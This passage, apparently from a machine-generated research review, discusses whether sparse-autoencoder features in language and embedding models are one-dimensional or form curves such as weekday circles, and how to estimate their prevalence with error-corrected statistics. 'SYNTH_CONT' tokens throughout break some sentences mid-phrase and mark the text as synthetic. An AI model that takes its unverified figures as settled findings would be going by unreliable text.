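They tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. The data came from about 90 million texts, and the SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents. Two latents counted as a match if the cosine between their decoder directions was at least 0.7, and each latent could match at most one other.

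| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Latents in a 4,096-latent SAE with a match in every larger SAE | 72.6% (Gemini), 69.4% (Nemotron) |
| The same, matched by activity instead of direction | 59.7% (Gemini), 66.4% (Nemotron) |
| Latents shared by SAEs trained on different sets of texts | 26% to 59% |
| Principal components shared by the same sets of texts | Mostly 0%, at most 15% |

A third test concerned broad features that seem to vanish as an SAE grows. For example, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" may replace a latent for words beginning with "a". The theory implies that a large enough SAE should recover both levels. On three hierarchies (word prefixes, cities and biological species), average recovery at every level was highest in SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. In some cases the broad feature weakened and then returned. This dip disappeared when the small SAEs could use as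 many active latents as the largest one, so their sparsity setting probably caused it.

These results count against the view that latents are arbitrary products of the SAE's size and training data. They are a weaker test of the theory's quantitative predictions. If atom frequencies fall with the square of their rank, the theorem guarantees a number of recovered atoms proportional to √m, which is 64 out of 4,096, or 1.6%, ignoring the constant. The theory predicts that some latents persist, but not that about 70% do.

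They are even weaker evidence about dimension. If 1% of a model's features were circles, the other 99% could produce all of this stability. The latents that tile a circle could also match at a threshold of 0.7, even if two SAEs divided the circle at different places. If the larger SAE has four evenly spaced latents on the circle, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.707.

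The theory explains clusters of similar decoder directions as "molecules", which are latents that blend several atoms because the SAE has too few latents or active slots to separate them. In a small SAE, the latents for the prefixes "ab" and "ap" are similar because both contain some of the "a" atom. For the 22 latents that best detected such prefixes, the median cosine between pairs was 0.144 in an SAE with about 33,000 latents and 0.008 in the largest SAE. If this holds generally, the clusters that Engels and colleagues searched would fade as SAEs grow, and a search of a very large SAE could miss circles that the model has. But spelling prefixes are separate categories with no natural positions between them, so they are a poor guide to what happens to months or colours.

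### Months and colours from activity alone

The Cornell researchers report the date pattern they obtained without decoder directions in an appendix called "An Atomic View of Feature Manifolds". They gave the Gemini model 366 dates, such as "February 29", and recorded how active each of 12 month-related latents in the largest SAE was on each date. They then plotted the principal components of the resulting 366-by-12 table. They did the same with eight colour-related latents and 374 colours written as hexadecimal codes.

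Discarding the latents' directions gives each latent its own perpendicular axis, so the shape has to come from latents that are active together. As a simplified example, suppose each month activates its own latent at strength 1 and the latents for the two neighbouring months at strength r. If r is 0, the twelve months are equally far apart, and any plane captures at most 18% of the variance. If r is 0.2, the months form a ring in calendar order, and the ring's plane captures 33% of the variance, rising to 50% when r is 0.5.

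So correlated one-dimensional features can form a ring. But an SAE that tiled a genuine circle would produce the same table, because neighbouring tiles overlap and distant ones don't. The appendix shows that the atomic theory is consistent with the shapes, which is the only claim made for it. It doesn't show that the ring is built from atoms rather than divided into them by the SAE.

The choice of latents also limits what the plots can show. The researchers say they chose the latents and filtered the colours "through exploratory inspection", and they don't report how many other selections they tried. They picked the colour latents from the sixteen most active on the colour data, and their filter removed about half of the 765 distinct colours. The work also covers only embedding models. The researchers call the internal activations of language models, where the circles for days and months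 were found, a natural next step.

### When a curve would absorb a growing autoencoder

If some features are continuous curves or surfaces, enlarging an SAE may not lead towards a stable list of atoms. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Eric Michaud, Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath) treats training as a budgeting problem. An SAE has N latents to divide among features. Feature i occurs with probability pᵢ, and the SAE's loss on it, L(nᵢ), depends on its number of latents nᵢ. The best division minimises

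Σ pᵢL(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ = N.

One latent removes nearly all the loss for an on-or-off feature, and a second adds nothing, so the SAE uses extra latents for new features. With a manifold, each additional latent may reduce the loss a little by covering another part of it. Adding a latent to a common manifold can therefore reduce the loss more than using it for a rare feature that the SAE has not yet found.

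To see when this becomes a problem, the researchers assumed that frequencies fall with rank as i^−(1+α) and that the loss on every feature falls as n^−β. The best allocation is then

nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

If α is smaller than β, γ is below 1 and the number of discovered features grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the number grows only as N^(1/γ). For example, with α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, ten times as many latents would yield only five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

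Whether this happens in practice depends on α and β, which nobody has measured well. To estimate β, the researchers trained SAEs on artificial hollow spheres and got about 0.05 in six to eight dimensions. To estimate α, they sorted the latents of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they are active. The frequencies fell with slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, which they took to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. By their own formula, however, the slope should equal −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put these SAEs in the harmless case. The frequencies of latents may also differ from those of the model's features.

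The paper leaves the question open for real SAEs. The evidence it presents as strongest is that tiling stopped early when the points on a manifold varied in strength, as weekday activations do in GPT-2. This suggests the harmless case. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to enlarge SAEs, but it isn't evidence that the features are one-dimensional. An SAE that stops at two latents per dimension would still use four latents for a circle, and all four would stay stable as the SAE grew.

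### Counting characters, described twice

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a case where both descriptions work. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, can continue text whose lines break at a fixed width. To do so, it has to track the number of characters since the last line break, compare that with the width, and judge whether the next word will fit.

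They first looked at the latents of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten latents responded to the character count, each over its own range. One was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts, and usually about two latents were active at a time.

They then averaged the model's activations for every count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variance. The ten latents reproduced this curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. So the count can be described as ten overlapping one-dimensional features or as a single curve in a six-dimensional subspace. Gurnee and colleagues call these descriptions dual and consider both accurate. Someone tallying features would therefore get ten under the first description and one under the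 second.

A single direction also does surprisingly well. A linear readout of the count had an R² of 0.985, which would normally pass for proof of a one-dimensional feature. But the way the model uses the count explains why it needs more. To detect the end of a line, an attention head, which is a part of the model that compares tokens, takes a dot product between the current count and the line width. If each were one number, the head could only multiply them, and the result would keep rising as the count rose. With positions on a circle, the head can rotate one set against the other. If each character corresponds to an angle ω, a rotation by five characters gives a score of

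cos(ω(i − k + 5))

for count i and width k, which peaks when five characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curve, at several different offsets.

The extra dimensions also help with precision. Fitting 150 distinguishable positions along a ray would need very large activations at the far end. A curve can separate neighbouring positions while keeping them all at similar distances from the origin.

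The ten latents can describe the same comparison. If the line width also had ten latents, the description would need a table of 100 weights to show how strongly each pair interacts. Gurnee and colleagues call the added length a "complexity tax" and consider the curve the simpler description where someone can find it. They also say the latents led them to the curve after their first attempts without latents failed.

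Causal tests don't distinguish between the descriptions, because the ten latents and the curve occupy the same six-dimensional subspace. Replacing the part of the activation in that subspace with the average for another count changed when the model broke the line, and deleting it did noticeable harm only where a line break came next. Both results show that the subspace matters, but either description predicts them.

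Crosscoders of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way, with some further splitting by line width. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that larger crosscoders don't keep using more latents to cover the curve. Latents can therefore persist across dictionary sizes even when each covers only a section of one curve, which weakens the argument that persistent latents are atomic features.

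### How much room a plane takes

The theoretical case against multidimensional features relies on the capacity bound from Engels and colleagues. The strength of that case depends on how close the bound is to the true capacity, and the proof gives reason to think the bound is far too low.

The proof starts with many single directions, no two of which have a cosine above some small limit, and groups them into bundles of m. Vectors in different bundles can each combine several directions, so small overlaps add up. To keep the overlap between bundles below δ, the cosines between the original directions must stay below δ/(m(1 + δ)). For planes (m = 2) and δ = 0.1, this lowers the limit from 0.1 to 0.045. The number of available directions depends exponentially on the square of the limit, so the proof guarantees far fewer of them.

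The upper bound on the number of features falls much less than the lower bound. Its exponent changes from being proportional to d to being proportional to d − m, a drop of 0.05% for planes in Mistral's 4,096 dimensions. Adding a second dimension to each feature could therefore reduce the number that fit by anything from a negligible to an enormous amount.

Drawing planes at random, instead of bundling directions, gives a better idea of how many fewer planes than directions fit in a space. In 4,096 dimensions, one can draw roughly 115,000 random directions, but only roughly 15,000 random planes, before expecting any two to overlap by more than 0.1. The bundling argument, applied to random directions in the same way, would give only about a dozen planes, even though the space has room for 2,048 exactly perpendicular ones.

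By this estimate, a plane takes up about as much room as eight directions. A circle for the days of the week therefore takes up about as much room as seven separate directions, and a circle for the months takes up less than twelve. Limited capacity is a reason not to use a plane for something that needs only one number, but not much of a reason to use a dozen one-dimensional features instead of one circle.

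Fitting many features into few dimensions can create curves. Gurnee and colleagues show this with an idealised set of 150 vectors, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. Compressing them into five dimensions produces a rippled curve, with faint similarities between points that are far apart. These similarities can be described either as interference between one-dimensional features in superposition or as ripples in a single curved manifold.

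### Observations that could decide

Most of the existing evidence is consistent with both one-dimensional and multidimensional features. Either a two-dimensional feature or packed or correlated one-dimensional features can produce an ordered ring. The interventions on days and months don't distinguish the two explanations either, since they would also affect separate day or month directions.

| Observation | If the features are one-dimensional | If the shape is one feature |
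|---|---|---|
| Ring or curve in a plot | Possible | Expected |
| Same latents in SAEs of different sizes | Expected | Possible, if the tiling is stable |
| Changing the position changes the answer | Expected | Expected |
| Directions of neighbouring latents as an SAE grows | Become nearly perpendicular, under the atomic theory | Stay similar |
| Effect of removing everything outside the plane | Loses part of each day's own direction, under the atomic theory | Little, if the plane is the whole feature |
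| Effect of a position between two values | A blend of the two values' effects | Can be an effect of its own |
| Weights that act on the shape | Free to differ for each value | Follow one shared transformation |

The first three rows can't distinguish between the accounts, but the other four might. The Cornell researchers could repeat their comparison of prefix directions on the twelve month latents, using the SAEs they have already trained. If the cosines between neighbouring months also fell to nearly zero, that would support the atomic theory, because a tiled circle should not produce that result.

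Engels and colleagues have already replaced Mistral's weekday activations with an average plus a position in the plane from the SAE cluster, and the intervention kept most of its effect. The parts of each day's direction outside the plane apparently mattered little for that task. This is some evidence against the atomic theory, but it is compatible with seven one-dimensional features packed into the plane, and the model may use the missing parts for other tasks.

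Testing a position between two days requires checking how it affects the model's output. If later layers use seven separate day features, an activation halfway between Monday and Tuesday should act like a mixture of the two. Asking the model about the time of day would be a better test than asking about the date, since a continuous representation could make "midnight" a more likely answer at the halfway point than at either day.

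A more general test would use the model's weights. A researcher could fit a rotation to how an attention head treats half of the values on a curve, then check whether it predicts how the head treats the other half. A rotation of the weekday plane is set by a single angle, while a table connecting seven days to seven days has 49 entries that could all differ. If one angle predicted those entries, the head would be using the arrangement of the days, which a list of seven features leaves out.

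Even then, the same model might have other circuits that respond only to Monday. The example of the thousand animals was designed this way, with some circuits that read animals and others that read attributes. No further experiment on such a model could show that one list of features is correct and the other mistaken, and the number of multidimensional features would depend on which circuits the researcher wanted to explain.

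## How often a search misses real features or reports false ones

Counting the features a search finds underestimates their prevalence if the search misses real ones and overestimates it if the search accepts false ones. Epidemiologists correct for the same errors when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and their method also works for features. It requires the search's sensitivity, which is the share of real features it finds, and its specificity, which is the share of non-features it correctly rejects, or one minus the false-alarm rate.

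### From yield to prevalence

The candidates that a search accepts are the real features it detects plus its false alarms:

yield = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (yield + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews how to use it.

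The search of Mistral 7B found two circles in about 2,000 clusters, a yield of 0.1%. Nobody has measured the share of real features the search detects (its sensitivity), so the figures below are illustrative. If the search reported no false features, prevalence is the yield divided by the sensitivity. A sensitivity of 50% would imply a prevalence of 0.2%, and a sensitivity of 5% would imply 2%. At 5% sensitivity, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval for prevalence of 0.24% to 7.2%.

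These percentages are shares of the candidates. A feature that the SAE scatters across many clusters never becomes a candidate, so it counts as a miss in the sensitivity of the whole procedure. If that sensitivity is 0.05, finding two features implies that the layer has about 40. That is 2% of the number of clusters, but the share of all the layer's features is still unknown.

False alarms make up a larger share of a search's finds when real features are rare. Suppose that 1% of 2,000 candidates are real, and that a search detects half of them and has a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. It will report 10 real features and about 50 false ones, so only 17% of its finds will be real. Even if it detected every real feature, only 29% of its finds would be real. A rate of 2.5% is plausible for an automatic ranking. In GPT-2, 25 of the 1,000 clusters had no recognised multidimensional meaning but ranked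 above the months cluster. If all 25 were false, the rate would be about 2.5%.

Correcting for false alarms on this scale requires knowing their rate very precisely. With the illustration's yield of 2.98%, a researcher who assumed a false-alarm rate of 2% would estimate a prevalence of 2.0%, while one who assumed 3% would get an estimate slightly below zero. Edwards and colleagues point out that such an impossible result rules out the assumed sensitivity and specificity. If a test does better than chance, its expected yield can't be lower than its false-alarm rate. The Mistral search accepted very little, so its false-alarm rate was low, probably no more than 0.36%.

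Correcting an estimate for test errors can make it much more uncertain, as an example from Edwards and colleagues shows. In a health survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV. To show with 95% confidence that a feature search has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, researchers would need to test it on about 3,000 known non-features and get no false alarms.

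### Searches for planted features

Researchers can measure sensitivity directly only if they know which features are present, so they plant features in artificial activations. In the first such test, Engels and colleagues planted two circles and recovered both. If the two circles are treated as a sample, this result is compatible with any sensitivity from 16% to 100%.

Bhalla and colleagues placed 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space: six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each artificial activation was the sum of points on four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these activations, varying k, the number of active latents, from 3 to 25. For each manifold, they then picked as many decoder directions as its subspace has dimensions and measured how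 much of the manifold the corresponding latents reconstructed.

Recovery was best at about k = 4, but the Ising couplings between latents showed the clearest groups with k between about 8 and 16. The higher range makes sense because four manifolds of these types need about 10.5 coordinates on average. Even in this small test, the best k for reconstructing the manifolds differs from the best k for finding them, and in a real model neither value is known.

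The test doesn't give a sensitivity, because Bhalla and colleagues used the true manifolds to select the latents. The score shows whether a good group of latents exists, but a search without the true manifolds might not find it. The grouping method didn't use them and still reproduced every type of shape, but the paper doesn't say how many of the 48 manifolds it recovered. The 48 manifolds also include at most 28 different shapes, because rescaling them all to the same overall size made the six circles identical, along with the six spheres, the six disks and the six segments.

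*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (August 2026) compared a block-sparse featurizer with an ordinary SAE of the same size. The planted features were 64 straight lines and 64 curved shapes, also in 128 dimensions and with four active at a time. In a second version of the data, certain features tended to occur together. The score for each planted feature is the share of its variance (R²) reconstructed by the unit whose activity tracked it best.

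| Method | Mean R², independent features | Mean R², correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE latents grouped by principal components | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping the latents after training recovered much of what the SAE had split up, but it did worse when features were correlated. The method groups latents that are active together, so it can merge two features that often co-occur. Such features, like days and months, are common in language, so the second column is the better guide to how the method would do on a language model.

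A mean R² of 0.77 could come from recovering every feature moderately well, or from recovering most of them perfectly and the rest not at all, so it isn't a sensitivity of 77%. On the correlated data, the study reports that the featurizer recovered 77% of the manifolds well, and 90% with a modified selection rule called Tournament Top-K. This rule selects blocks in order of strength and skips any that overlap too much with a block already selected, which discourages two blocks from sharing one feature.

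The other experiments show that these figures depend heavily on the random seed and the number of active blocks. Across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, lines, spheres, helices and tori were almost always recovered, while other shapes were recovered in some runs but not others. Every feature had a single block to itself in at least one of the ten runs, so pooling several runs could raise sensitivity considerably, though it would also pool their false positives. When the number of active blocks was raised from four, the true number of active features, to eight, no feature had a single block to itself, so a search that counted one block per feature would have gone from finding most features to finding none.

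An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss the features in them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three SAE designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance in artificial activations but recovered almost none of the planted one-dimensional features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data. A cluster search isn't reliable if the SAE it uses has missed the features.

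### Why a real model is harder

Planted features have far more dimensions available, relative to their number, than real ones do. The 48 manifolds need 126 dimensions in total and have 128 available, so the data contain no superposition by Bhalla and colleagues' definition, although the randomly placed subspaces overlap. The August 2026 features need at most 256 dimensions, twice the number available. By comparison, the GPT-2 SAE in the original search had about 32 latents for every dimension of the model.

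They are also active much more often. Each of the 48 manifolds is active on 8.3% of the artificial activations, and each of the 128 features on 3.1%. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports average activation rates of 0.44% for SAE latents that reappeared when training was repeated with another seed, and 0.18% for those that didn't. If rare features are similarly unstable, tests on common ones overstate a search's sensitivity to rare features, which may be most of the features in a model.

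Bhalla and colleagues also made the search easier by giving the manifolds equal size. Otherwise, large manifolds would dominate training and an SAE would treat small ones as noise. Manifolds in a real model can vary in size, so a search there can miss the small ones.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) addresses several of these problems with a much larger artificial set, in which features are correlated, form hierarchies and differ greatly in frequency. But its features are single directions, so it can't measure how well a search finds circles. A natural next step would be to add a known share of curved features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trains a model on ordinary language and designs its internal units to be interpretable. Researchers can check their methods against these units in real text, but the units are again individual neurons.

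Artificial activations also leave out the last step of the original search, in which a person looks at a plot and recognises the days of the week, because a planted circle has no meaning to recognise. The 77% figure therefore applies to finding a shape, and a search that counts only interpretable shapes will find fewer. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) makes a similar point about automated descriptions of latents, which need real text and so can't be checked against artificial features.

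### Errors in the scores

The separability and mixture indices can be misleading even when a feature reaches the scoring stage intact. Engels and colleagues computed them only on two-dimensional projections, which hides higher-dimensional structure. The separability index is infinite for a uniform circle, but only 0.79 bits for any two coordinates of a sphere in three dimensions and 0.21 bits for any two coordinates of its four-dimensional counterpart. All three shapes are irreducible, but the last would fall well below the 0.5 bits that Engels and colleagues treated as a sign of separability. In still higher dimensions, the projection approaches a Gaussian cloud and the index approaches zero.

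Averaging over planes weakens the signal further. The ranking of GPT-2 clusters averaged the scores of four planes, each made of two neighbouring components. Suppose a cluster has a clean circle in components 2 and 3, and its other components are independent of the circle and of each other. Only one of the four planes contains any dependence, so the mean separability index is a quarter of the circle's own. Clusters with fewer latents have fewer planes. A cluster with three latents has two, so the same circle would keep half of its index. The ranking therefore favours small clusters for a reason unrelated to their shape. Taking the best plane would avoid this, but would make high scores from noise more likely.

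Statisticians have worked out roughly how much a small sample inflates mutual information, which equals the entropy of each coordinate added together, minus the entropy of the pair. A small sample looks less spread out than its source, so it understates an entropy, by about the number of cells minus one, divided by 2N for N points. The grid for the pair has many more cells than either coordinate alone, so its entropy falls short by much more, and subtracting it leaves too large a result. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) proves that with r rows and s columns, all of whose cells can be filled, the excess is about

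(r − 1)(s − 1) / 2N.

When many cells stay empty, researchers often count only the occupied ones, as in *pH-Driven β2AR Dynamics Reveal Loop-Mediated Allosteric Communication*, a study of protein motion:

(occupied cells − occupied rows − occupied columns + 1) / 2N

Both formulas give natural units, which have to be divided by 0.693 to give bits.

The table applies the second formula to the earlier example of points drawn at random from a square. After the rescaling that Engels and colleagues used, the square covers about 23 rows and 23 columns of their 40-by-40 grid. The correct answer is zero in every row of the table.

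| Points | Occupied cells | Mutual information from the grid (bits) | Correction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 529 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 449 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 323 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 91 | 2.25 | 0.34 |

At 100 points, a square filled with noise has more than twice the index of the clearest weekday plane in GPT-2. The correction barely helps, because almost every point is alone in its cell. The first formula subtracts too much, leaving −1.2 bits. How much this distorted the GPT-2 ranking depends on how many tokens activated each cluster, but it inflated the scores of rare clusters.

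More elaborate corrections don't solve the problem. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compared four of them on data from small networks. The standard correction averaged 0.114 bits and hardly mattered when the table of counts was well filled, but it averaged 3.7 bits and often produced negative values when the table was thinly filled. The other methods gave numbers that looked plausible but were also unreliable, which is arguably worse. The only real remedies for rare clusters are more text and a coarser grid.

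Randomly shuffling the values of one coordinate is a more direct check, because it breaks the link with the other coordinate, so any mutual information that remains is bias. *History biases reveal novel dissociations between perceptual and metacognitive decision-making*, a study of human judgements, used 1,000 shuffles for each participant, set the threshold at the 95th percentile, and then estimated how common each effect was in the population. A feature search would need a stricter threshold, since the 95th percentile would let through about 50 of every 1,000 clusters with no structure.

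According to *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* (2019), shuffling may fail as a check on bias when the coordinates come from a high-dimensional space. A cluster search also uses the data to find the principal components and the lowest-scoring rotation, so a fair control has to repeat both steps after the shuffle. In neuroscience, *Describing complex cells in primary visual cortex* estimates the bias from features known to carry no information, as a function of the number of occupied cells, and subtracts the expected bias for each new case. A cluster search could do the same with structureless clusters of different sizes.

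### A study that could estimate prevalence

A defensible estimate of prevalence requires defining what counts as a candidate and drawing a random sample of candidates, which the GPT-2 search didn't do. If 1% of candidates were irreducible multidimensional features and the search detected half of them (a sensitivity of 0.5), a random sample of 2,000 would yield about 10 detections. That would put prevalence between roughly 0.5% and 1.8%, before allowing for uncertainty in the sensitivity.

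To measure sensitivity, researchers could add circles, spheres and other shapes to a language model's activations on chosen sets of tokens, train a new SAE on the result, and run the entire search without telling the people who inspect the plots which features are planted. The SAE would have to capture the planted features along with everything else the model represents. If the search found 50 of 100 planted features, the estimated range for its sensitivity would be 40% to 60%. If it found 5 of 100, the range would be 1.6% to 11%, which alone would make the prevalence estimate uncertain by a factor of seven.

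The result applies only to features like the planted ones. Edwards and colleagues stress the same condition for medical tests, whose sensitivity and specificity must be the same in the main study as in the validation study. Researchers would therefore need to vary the size, frequency and dimension of the planted features and report sensitivity for each combination. They would still have to guess which combinations are typical of the model's own features, so they should give the result as a range.

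Measuring how often a search reports false positives requires two kinds of controls. Shuffled clusters show how often noise passes the tests, but shuffling also destroys the dependence between unrelated labels in a one-hot code, so these controls can't show how often such a code passes as irreducible. To measure that, researchers would have to plant groups of one-dimensional features, including sets of unrelated tokens, pairs that vary independently, and correlated features arranged in a ring. They would also have to decide in advance whether a single ordered quantity that bends into an arch counts as a multidimensional feature, since it passes the tests based on the indices.

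The tests also need to handle features with more than two dimensions. A grid with 40 divisions per axis has 64,000 cells in three dimensions and 2.56 million in four, and a rare feature has too few data points to fill them. Methods based on the distances between neighbouring points avoid the grid, but they need their own checks for bias. There are also more possible splits to search, because a four-dimensional feature could separate into one and three dimensions or into two and two, each at any rotation.

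Causal tests on a random subset would then check the statistical results. For each subspace, researchers would replace a token's position in it with another token's and see whether the output changes as expected if the proposed feature is real. They would compare the effect with those of replacing the best single direction and a random subspace of the same size. The subset should include rejected candidates, because only those can reveal what the search missed. A small sample of them would not be enough, because even if none of 50 turned out to be real, up to 6% of all rejected candidates still could be. Testing more of the candidates that narrowly failed, and weighting the results to correct for this, would use the effort better.

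The error bars have to include variation from both the choice of text and the training of the SAE. Tokens in one document aren't independent, so Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, resample whole documents to get confidence intervals for how closely two SAEs match. Their method also lets one latent correspond to several in the other SAE, which would help researchers avoid counting a split feature twice. Their intervals don't include variation from SAE training, so the study would also need to repeat training with different seeds. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), fewer than 4% of latents had a close match in an SAE trained on the same model with another seed, although statistics for the whole population of latents were stable. A count of irreducible features might also be stable, even if different seeds produced different lists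 of features.

No published study seems to have combined these steps for multidimensional features, but several have carried out one of them. In Levinson's comparison, 13 real clusters and three random groups of latents passed the screen. This suggests a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%, which would mean that nearly a quarter of the clusters that passed were false, though random grouping may make these estimates too low. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) limits the share of false finds by comparing latents with artificial decoys. However, it tests latents individually against labelled tasks, and only the most active ones, so it leaves out rare features.

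Computing power is unlikely to prevent a test with planted features. Engels and colleagues trained their Mistral SAEs in about 36 hours on a single V100 graphics processor, after spending 60 hours saving the activations. Ten more training runs with planted features would take about 15 days on the same hardware. Inspecting thousands of plots without knowing which show real features would probably take longer.
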